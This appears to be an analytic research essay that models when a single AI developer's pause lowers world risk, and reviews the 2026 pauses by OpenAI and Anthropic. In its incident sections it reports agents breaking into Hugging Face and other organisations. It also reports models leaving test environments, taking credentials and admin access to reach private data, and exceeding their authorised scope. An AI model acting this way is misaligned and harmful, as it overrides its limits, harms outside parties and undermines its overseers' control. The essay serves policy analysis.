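The first part is the cost of pausing. It multiplies the chance that the pause hands the decisive system to a rival by the extra danger of the rival's system. The second part is the benefit. A pause therefore lowers the world's risk if

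s > (q − p)(r − d) / (1 − p)

Values for d and r can come from a defence of Anthropic on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley imagines a company that thinks things have about an 80% chance of going right if it develops AI quickly, but only about 60% if anyone else in the race does. For such a company, he writes, stopping alone "becomes a bad bet". His figures imply that d is 20% and r is 40%. He doesn't give q or p, so the values used here, 30% for q and 10% for p, are invented.

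If the company continues, the risk is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%. If it pauses and nobody reacts, the risk is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 40% = 38%. By itself, the pause raises the risk by 4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it also lowers rivals' risk by more than 4 / 0.9, or about 4.4 points.

On these numbers, RogerDearnaley is right that a pause with no effect on others would be a mistake, but a much smaller one than the gap between 80% and 60%. Those figures would describe the world's prospects only if the company were certain to build the decisive system by continuing and certain not to after pausing. If the company has a 30% chance of building that system, its decision accounts for only part of the 20-point difference.

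The figures also do not fit easily with Amodei's overall estimate of doom, which the same comment puts at 15% to 25%. If d is 20% and r is 40%, the overall risk can be 25%, the top of that range, only if q is 75%. Anyone who accepts all these figures must think that Anthropic is very likely to build the decisive system. If a developer published q, d and r together, readers could check whether they fit its overall estimate.

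### Why the overall level of risk matters so little

Now suppose that the developer is only slightly safer than its rivals, with d at 35% instead of 20%. The risk is 38.5% if it continues and 39.5% if it pauses and the pause has no effect. Lowering rivals' risk by 1.1 points would offset this one-point increase.

| Assumptions (q is 30% and p is 10% unless stated) | Risk if it continues | Risk if it pauses and nobody reacts | Fall in rivals' risk needed |
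|---|---|---|---|
| d = 20%, r = 40% | 34% | 38% | 4.4 points |
| d = 35%, r = 40% | 38.5% | 39.5% | 1.1 points |
| d = 1%, r = 40% | 28.3% | 36.1% | 8.7 points |
| d = 5%, r = 25% | 19% | 23% | 4.4 points |
| d = 60%, r = 80% | 74% | 78% | 4.4 points |
| d = 20%, r = 40%, q = 100%, p = 0% | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

An optimist who puts the risk at 19% and a pessimist who puts it at 74% need a pause to lower rivals' risk by the same number of points to justify it, because both think the developer is 20 points safer than its rivals. A pause may be more likely to cut rivals' risk by some proportion than by a fixed number of points, which would make it easier to justify when the risk is high. But a careful company's safety advantage may also be proportional to the risk. If d and r both halve, to 10% and 20%, the pause has to lower r by only 2.2 points, which is still 11% of r.

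This is surprising, since arguments about pausing so often turn into arguments about the probability of doom. That probability matters much more for a coordinated pause. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers two players who could each build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing happens. If one of them breaks the pause, it either wins or destroys everyone. It gains by breaking the pause only while

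(chance of success × value of winning) > (chance of doom × badness of doom)

A 10% chance of doom is enough to remove the temptation to go ahead if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if doom is 99 times as bad. Each player would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same.

The overall risk of building AI matters in deciding whether all companies should pause together, because nobody would then be building it. If one company pauses alone, others will build it anyway. The probabilities that Amodei and Musk have given in interviews are therefore a good reason for them to seek an agreement, but they are little help in deciding whether either should stop without one.

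### How much ground a pause loses

How much risk pausing adds also depends on q − p, the amount by which it reduces the developer's chance of being decisive. In this model, a delay short enough to leave that chance unchanged adds no risk, even if rivals are far more dangerous. If the developer uses the time to lower d from 20% to 15%, the world's risk falls from 34% to 32.5%. With d at 15%, a delay that reduces the chance of being decisive still lowers the world's risk as long as that chance stays above 24%.

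No developer has published an estimate of such a chance. According to WPXI, Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Tech Trenches quotes him as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June 2026. Anthropic also warned investors in its stock market filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. These statements suggest that q falls during a long delay, but not by how much.

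A developer that loses its lead may still reach the frontier later. Anthropic did so after holding back the first Claude, for roughly six months by Amodei's account at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. But the field was less crowded then, and Anthropic delayed a release rather than a training run. Also, if METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did a year ago, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

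In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how a leader that halts loses its lead, though for countries rather than companies. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to copy, so it needs twelve months to catch up instead of six.

Gan estimates an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The chance falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both pause. In this example, the lone pause reduces the risk almost as much as the mutual one because the leader stays ahead and enters the most dangerous stage with an extra year of safety research. If the leader paused alone for more than twelve months, the follower would overtake it.

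These are not forecasts. Gan takes some important inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe when one frontier develops at full speed. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the first country finishes. A company whose nearest rival was only two or three months behind would also have less room to pause than the leading country in the example.

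Gan also finds that the leading developer can raise the world's risk by slowing down when its follower does not. A monthly limit on risk and a rule that makes the leader use older models for its AI research both have this effect, though they make the leader's own systems safer. Both slow the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. A company deciding how long to pause should therefore also consider when to pause.

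The other unknown is how much safer a delay would make the developer's system. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's main scenario, a company that put all its computing power into safety would halve the danger at any given level of capability in 2.9 months. At that rate, six weeks would lower d from 20% to about 15%. If the company put only 5% of its computing power into safety, which Gan treats as normal, six weeks would lower d only to about 18%.

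Those figures are only as good as the AI Futures Project's judgements, because Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to those judgements. But they suggest that a developer announcing a delay could publish how much safety work it will do in that time and how far it expects the risk to fall.

### How rivals respond

In the main example, a pause has to lower rivals' risk by 4.4 points, which it could do by persuading them to stop. If stopping removed their risk entirely, the pause would need to raise the chance that they stop by 11 percentage points. If the developer were only slightly safer than its rivals, with d at 35%, about 3 points would be enough. A lone pause could therefore be worth trying even if it would probably fail to start a global one, since in the main example a one-in-nine chance of success would be roughly enough to justify it.

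Rivals might also slow down without stopping. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize but would all suffer from a catastrophe. If they race, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists. In the model, a shared rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

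If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule. Gan also warns that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works, so they won't necessarily slow down too. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it doesn't show that a lone pause is useless, because a reduction much smaller than 71 points could still be more than 4.4 points.

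There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward one step. The unsafe choice moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more right away, but raised the chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

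The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. However, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to play more safely when they were ahead.

If executives behaved like this, a pause would help in two ways, because rivals would see a competitor acting safely and also be further ahead. But the company that paused would be behind when it resumed and might then cut corners, which would raise d.

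This experiment is weak evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. Also, unlike an AI company, which risks other people's lives, the players risked only their own winnings.

A company that is well behind the leader may have more reason to pause than the leader has. *Pause from Behind Losing Heroically* argues that under certain conditions a developer at the back should stop racing and make this credible to the leader, who might then find it best to pause too. In the formula, if a company has almost no chance of being decisive, q and p are both near zero, so pausing sacrifices almost nothing and even a tiny effect on the leader would justify it. However, the leader may not care what happens far behind it, especially if another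 rival is close.

So far r has fallen only because rivals react to the pause. But if the company's presence makes everyone hurry, pausing could also make its own eventual system safer. If a pause slows the whole field enough to lower both d and r by the same amount, it is worthwhile in the main example when that amount is more than 4 points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give one reason to expect some such effect, since they say fierce competition moves people and AI labour from safety research to capabilities.

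In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the good practices that rivals copy from Anthropic do little to make up for how much it speeds up the race, because he considers even Anthropic's own practices badly inadequate.

Rivals could also react harmfully. If they hurried to exploit the pause, as Karnofsky fears, and their risk rose by 3 points, the world's risk would be 40.7% instead of 38%. No developer has published an estimate of s, positive or negative. Anthropic has argued that one company stopping would achieve little, which implies that s is small, but a small s can be enough if r − d is also small.

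### Adding the benefits that a pause delays

So far the formula counts only catastrophe. Call the lost benefits b, measured by the number of points of catastrophe risk that would be equally bad. A pause is then worthwhile if

(1 − p) × s > (q − p)(r − d) + b

If the lost benefits are as bad as one extra point of risk, the pause in the main example has to lower rivals' risk by 5.6 points instead of 4.4 to be worthwhile. Lost benefits could also outweigh the gain from a short delay. The delay in the earlier example lowers the world's risk by 1.5 points, so it isn't worthwhile if b is 2.

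If only one company pauses, b should be fairly small, because customers can buy another company's model and a medicine helps patients equally whichever company's AI discovers it. The pausing company's lost revenue shouldn't count as a loss to the world if its customers went elsewhere. The world would lose more if every company paused, because nobody could supply the missing models.

Gan examines a policy that directs a great deal of computing power towards safety. It leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan estimates that under this policy customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. Gan deliberately doesn't convert the lost services into an equivalent amount of risk.

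Anyone deciding whether to pause has to make that conversion, at least implicitly, and people will make it differently. An elderly executive who hopes for life-extending medicine might put b much higher than a healthy twenty-year-old. No developer has published its own value for b, so outsiders can't tell whose interests it reflects.

### Judging oneself safer

The most questionable input is r − d, because the developer has to judge how much safer it is than its competitors. SaferAI's scores suggest that Anthropic's published policy was better than most, but they can't be turned into probabilities of catastrophe. No developer has published d for its own systems or r for anyone else's.

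Outsiders can only guess at Amodei's estimates. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post expects he would put the risk very low, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic reached superintelligence first with him in charge. If he also thought that r was 40%, a pause would have to lower rivals' risk by 8.7 points, about twice as much as in the main example. But Mowshowitz can't find an explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such a system safely.

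A company is likely to overrate itself for several reasons. People who think it is unusually careful are more likely to join, and those who change their minds are more likely to leave. Employees know their own safeguards in detail but hear about a rival mostly when something goes wrong there. The company also earns a great deal of money if it concludes that it should continue. RogerDearnaley thinks that Amodei lost confidence in Altman's judgement after working closely with him. That experience is evidence, but it concerns one person and is several years old.

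Suppose two companies each honestly estimate their own risk at 20% and the other's at 40%. Both calculate that pausing would raise the overall risk by 4 percentage points, so both continue, but they can't both be right. If the true figure for each is 30%, pausing would not raise the overall risk, and either company should pause if it expected even a slight good effect on the other.

A company can partly guard against this bias by working backwards. If it expects a pause to lower rivals' risk by 2 points, then with q at 30% and p at 10%, continuing is justified only if its own system is at least 9 points safer:

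r − d > (1 − p) × s / (q − p) = 0.9 × 2 / 0.2 = 9 points

The developer can then ask people with less at stake whether they think the nine-point difference is real. METR would be a reasonable choice, since it has seen unreleased models at four companies. Employees who used to work for a rival could also give anonymous estimates for both companies.

The effect of a pause also depends on which rival would benefit. If all of the 20 points of probability the company gave up went to a careful rival with a risk of 25%, the pause would raise the overall risk by 1 percentage point instead of 4, even if other competitors were much worse. A company that wants to continue will naturally think of its most careless competitor, and may therefore overestimate the risk of pausing.

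### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that only one system matters in the end. In Gan's model of three companies, a catastrophe can start at any of them, and in the cases Gan calculates, total risk rises as more companies join the race. If Gan's model is more realistic, the formula makes pausing look worse than it is, because it ignores the danger a company adds by continuing even when a rival reaches superintelligence first.

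People also fear losing for reasons other than catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries and separately counts the harm of being subordinated to the winner. A country that races in this model accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. If that risk is the same whoever wins, r − d is zero, and fear of the other country becomes the main reason to race. This could matter a lot to an American company worried about China, but it matters much less if the company's pause would mostly help another American company.

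A single calculation can't account for the value of waiting for information either. A developer might continue this month because it expects much better evidence next month, or pause now because stopping will be harder later. It would have to re-estimate the inputs as its lead and its safeguards changed.

Finally, the formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad, whoever causes it. In the main example, continuing lowers the world's risk from 38% to 34% but raises the chance that the developer's own system causes the catastrophe from 2% to 6%. Someone could accept every number in the example and still say the developer must stop, because they think no company may impose a 6% chance of mass death on people who haven't agreed to it. A developer that disagrees should publish the 6% beside the 34%, so that people know what it is asking them to accept.

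## What the pauses and delays of 2026 showed

Nobody has published the inputs to that formula, but OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down at least twice in the second half of 2026 while their rivals continued. These episodes offer some evidence of how competitors and investors react when one developer slows down, and how much that developer explains.

### OpenAI's pause in August

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability in the company's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

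OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Models learn much of their behaviour as agents at this stage, so pausing it was sensible after agents had attacked somebody. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that the company had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

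OpenAI was also slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT told Axios that if everyone except Anthropic was slowing down, Anthropic would most likely reach AGI first. Astra's delay was short. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the start of the rollout to 3 September, six days after OpenAI restarted the large run.

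### Anthropic's suspension of tests and training

Anthropic stopped some work that summer because of its own accidents. News from OpenAI had prompted it to search its records, and on 30 July it announced that its models had hacked three organisations during tests.

Anthropic later gave more detail about failures of this kind in the filing for its share offering. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error had left the environment connected to the internet, despite instructions to disable web access. One model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to become an administrator of somebody else's system, obtained more credentials, changed settings and reached a person's private data. Anthropic found no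 evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other.

Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave the length of the pause as several weeks.

The sequence suggests that OpenAI influenced Anthropic more by disclosing an accident than by pausing. Anthropic looked for similar accidents, found some, and stopped the work that had produced them. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test. Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

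### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's 11-day halt in September was broader than its August pause, because it covered testing and some uses of the most capable models as well as training. The public account of what triggered it was unclear. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) pointed to the model that reached the internet on 20 September, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) pointed to incidents over the summer. OpenAI said, according to the Associated Press, that it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI could judge.

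On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. KTVU adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI seems to have rejected a finished product for the right reason, and the decision deserves more credit than it got. But OpenAI kept developing the series. By the end of November, according to Diario TI, it had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the level at which its policy requires safeguards before release.

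In November OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). This is plausible, since Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. But Anthropic must have prepared the release long before, and it can't have been exploiting an announcement that OpenAI hadn't yet made. OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, which Altman ruled out for 2026 as "ill-advised" given the worries about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). That might turn out to be the most expensive delay of all, but the wider alarm about AI caused it at least as much as the pause did.

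### One Anthropic delay or two

Anthropic's public filing of 26 October included about 94 pages of risk factors. In one risk factor, quoted by Tech Trenches, the company disclosed that it had recently decided to postpone pretraining its next base model "for more than a month" to better protect the weights against theft. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for its next generation of models and had therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January.

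The two passages very probably describe the same delay. Both concern the pretraining of the next frontier model and give protecting its weights as a main reason, and six weeks is more than a month. Tech Trenches also treats them as one delay, though the blogger is inferring this from the wording, without confirmation from Anthropic.

The accounts seem to conflict on when the delay happened. NDTV reports that Anthropic "paused training" for more than a month, which suggests the pause had already happened by 26 October, but Amodei says pretraining was due to start in November. If both are right, there were two delays. The simpler explanation is that in October Anthropic was describing a decision about the following months, and the reporter thought the pause was already over. The wording Tech Trenches quotes is consistent with this, because a company can decide on a delay of more than a month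 before the delay begins.

Even on that reading, the description changed between October and November. The delay became "at least six weeks", and Amodei named alignment, along with security, as a main purpose. Perhaps the plan expanded, or perhaps Anthropic told investors only the part it thought they needed to know.

The filing is better evidence than the essay that the delay is real, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can end up in court. Tech Trenches is scathing about Anthropic's motives but believes for this reason that some delay really happened. Anthropic was also more open about the downsides in the filing, where it warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. In the essay, Amodei mostly explains the benefits. Someone weighing the decision would want to see the benefits and downsides together.

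### What else Anthropic held back

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is to last until the company's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, have improved, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause applies to "some" frontier models, which seems more accurate because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It would help to know which models Anthropic is holding back and how much the filters must improve.

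Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to safety and security, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Dozens of people from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models had already moved. These transfers are harder to dismiss as public relations than a change of date, because the people who move can't also work full-time on the next model's abilities.

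Anthropic is also training sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, replacing outside software with its own and reviewing its training data. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The number is impressive but hard for outsiders to interpret without knowing how many issues were serious and how many remain. A company that had neglected its security for years could also report a large number.

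In the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes from the essay, Amodei says that Anthropic fell short of a higher standard and that the delay gives the company time to improve, but he doesn't define the standard. If training starts in January, readers of that paragraph will know that Anthropic is satisfied with its progress but not what it achieved.

Constantin reports that a few weeks before the essay, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. That answers the question Cotra had raised about METR's findings. Under the company's policy, its promises to delay should now depend on what it knows about competitors. Amodei mentions neither the threshold nor Appendix A when he announces the postponement. Diario TI reports that he presents Anthropic's measures as voluntary experiments. Readers therefore can't tell whether the policy would have required the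 postponement anyway.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period that works differently from a pause. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may still use it for alignment, safety and security work once the company has approved it for internal use, and they can continue capabilities research with older models.

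A waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the loop of AI improving AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) explains that Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait keeps the loop from accelerating out of control and gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

The cost depends on how much better the new model is than the one researchers have to keep using:

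days lost = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model, they would do as much as in 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, the wait sets them back seven days. The delay therefore grows as self-improvement gets faster, which is what one would want from a measure meant to control it.

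At 2.3 days, though, it isn't much of a slowdown. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, and to let a qualified agency extend it. With a 90-day wait, the delays in the same two examples would be 15 and 45 days. According to Diario TI, he admits that Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one he proposes. He calls it an experiment and says the wait may get longer.

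Two weeks is also a short time to learn how a model behaves. At the rate Anthropic reported in August, its researchers would read about 100 suspicious records of internal use in that time.

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of the jobs that used the new model. Classifying the work is hard even in good faith, because a researcher who uses the new model to build better tools for safety experiments may also be building better tools for training its successor. METR's embedded team might be able to examine such a log, and Anthropic could ask the team to publish its findings.

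### The cases side by side

The entries below come from company statements and press coverage. "None reported" means the coverage doesn't mention one, though a company may have given one somewhere that got less attention.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length | Condition for resuming | Risk estimate | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning; the largest planned run | Work towards releasing Astra | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | None reported | Couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities | None reported |
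| Anthropic, summer | Models entered real systems during tests | Some cyber tests; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Lower-risk training | Several weeks | None reported | Misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" | None reported |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet; agents had probed government sites | Training, testing and some uses of its most capable models | Safety and security work | 11 days | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards | None reported | None reported |
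| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | The planned October release | Development of GPT-6.2 Astra | No end date reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic, November | A new, higher standard; no incident | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research; some releases | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | None reported | Stopping altogether, rejected in a sentence |

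The companies explained their accidents fairly well but their decisions poorly. Readers can find out how a model got from a stored password to a stranger's private data, but they will find it much harder to learn why OpenAI thought 11 days were enough.

Both companies had other options worth discussing. OpenAI could have asked an outside evaluator to confirm its new safeguards before it restarted training. Anthropic could have started pretraining on time and delayed the internal use of the finished model instead, which would have protected the weights less but caused less delay. Perhaps they considered these options and had good reasons to reject them.

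Anthropic described misalignment risk in general as "low." That is the closest thing to a risk estimate, but it doesn't measure how much danger the suspension removed.

### Why Anthropic's shares rose

On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. Other things were pushing the price up, so the rise doesn't prove that developers have been much too afraid of how investors would react to a delay.

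Anthropic's shares had already risen about 11% on the Friday before. *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported at 13:53 UTC on Monday that they were up more than 3% before trading opened. Lotz (2026) broke the news of the training delay on Axios about 15 minutes later, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Some traders may have read the essay before then, but the Friday rise can't have been a reaction to it.

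MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic at Monday's close, so those funds had to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of AI safety. The price was about $98.85 early in the day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so about $7 of the gain came early and $7.60 came later. That fits heavy buying by index funds towards the close, but it also fits investors slowly making up their minds about the essay.

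The wider market explains little of the 16% rise in Anthropic's shares. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day and the S&P 500 rose 0.64%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). But Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were very volatile. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* reports that they opened at $111.50, fell below their offer price of $83 and then recovered. A 16% rise therefore means less than it would for a steadier stock, such as an electricity company's.

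A more basic problem is that, if the filing and the essay describe the same delay, investors had already known about it for five weeks. Everyone who bought shares in the offering could have read that pretraining would start more than a month late. The essay did contain other news, including the proposal for a law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that such rules would let established companies that can afford many lawyers shut out new competitors. An investor who agreed with him might buy Anthropic's shares because they expected regulation to protect the company, rather than because they wanted to reward its restraint.

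The weaker finding that a disclosed delay didn't frighten investors away is still useful. Anthropic completed its record share offering after warning them about the delay. Its sales didn't visibly suffer from the summer's suspension either. NPR gives its revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, and Mint gives $33.24 billion for the first nine months, so the third quarter alone brought in about $16.9 billion. We can't infer much from this about a long pause, because a postponed training run would hurt revenue only months later, when customers notice that the model they expected hasn't arrived.

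### What rivals did meanwhile

Google did not appear to slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's essay was published, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap.

Google released Neon more than three weeks after Anthropic's delay became public. That fits the premise that rivals will continue, but it is weak evidence, since few companies would cancel a nearly finished model because a competitor had postponed starting one. If Anthropic's delay influenced Google, the effect would show up in Google's next training run, and outsiders can't see the plans for that run.

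OpenAI responded that day but did not match Anthropic's delay, which would have required postponing a comparable training run or adopting its own waiting period. In a post a few hours after Amodei's, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) mentions the September pause but no new one. OpenAI's post built on Pachocki's essay of 22 November, so the company had probably been working on the idea before it saw Amodei's post.

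OpenAI promised to publish figures on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, even though they are commercially sensitive. This is a real step in disclosure, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes three limits. The figures are hard to compare between companies, they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify them because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

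OpenAI could also fairly answer that it had slowed down first. RogerDearnaley, the commenter whose figures were used in the main example of the formula, guesses that safety problems set OpenAI back that autumn by about as much time as Anthropic's delay would set Anthropic back. If he is right, Anthropic's delay left the two companies roughly where they had been relative to each other, without either having to agree to anything.

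Reports from these weeks contain much less about Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. That is unfortunate, because the case against a developer pausing alone depends mostly on what the least careful companies would do.

### Whether the delay cost anything

Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of their training anyway. In that case the company would have presented an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. Others thought this unlikely. One argued that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Another thought Anthropic wouldn't ruin its reputation for such a small gain, at least until superintelligence was only months away.

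These are reasonable arguments against an outright lie, but Archimedes' version doesn't require one. Anthropic could have really moved the date and still lost very little, because the chips it had reserved for pretraining could do other useful work. To check this, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic used those chips in November and December. That is close to the question about computing power that Anthropic had removed from METR's study.

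Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and if Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. According to UA.News, the smaller-scale research will make up for some of that time, but by no means all. If it makes up a third, the net loss is four weeks, and less relative to a rival that has also just lost several weeks. RogerDearnaley also suspects that Anthropic worries less about China than it used to, because Chinese companies now find it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones. Being less worried about competitors catching up would make it easier for Anthropic to accept a delay.

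Anthropic gave up more by holding Mythos back from February to June, if Amodei is right that this used up a significant part of its lead. That delay also shows how a company can lose ground by holding a model back without getting the full benefit. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the same day Anthropic announced that the model was too dangerous for the public. This supports Anthropic's decision to use its latest delay partly for security work.

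Supporters of a pause by a single developer can fairly say that nobody has tried their proposal, a verified three-month stop with an open invitation for rivals to join. OpenAI stopped for 11 days after an accident. Anthropic postponed one run, continued its smaller-scale research and didn't invite anyone to join the delay, though it did ask for a law.

Pauses that follow accidents are especially poor tests of whether a pause can persuade others. When a company halts training because its agents have just broken into someone's servers, a rival can conclude that the company was careless and continue its own training. A pause without an accident should be more convincing, because the company could have continued without embarrassment. Anthropic's latest delay is the only one of the five cases that did not follow an accident, but it is also the one where outsiders find it hardest to verify what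 the company gave up.

Lifland thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if those talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. A foreign government watching Anthropic in November would have seen it start one training run late while raising a record amount of money, which is unlikely to have changed that government's plans.

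When Anthropic decides in January whether to start training, it could still make the delay more informative by publishing the standard it had set, the tests it used, and METR's opinion on whether it passed.
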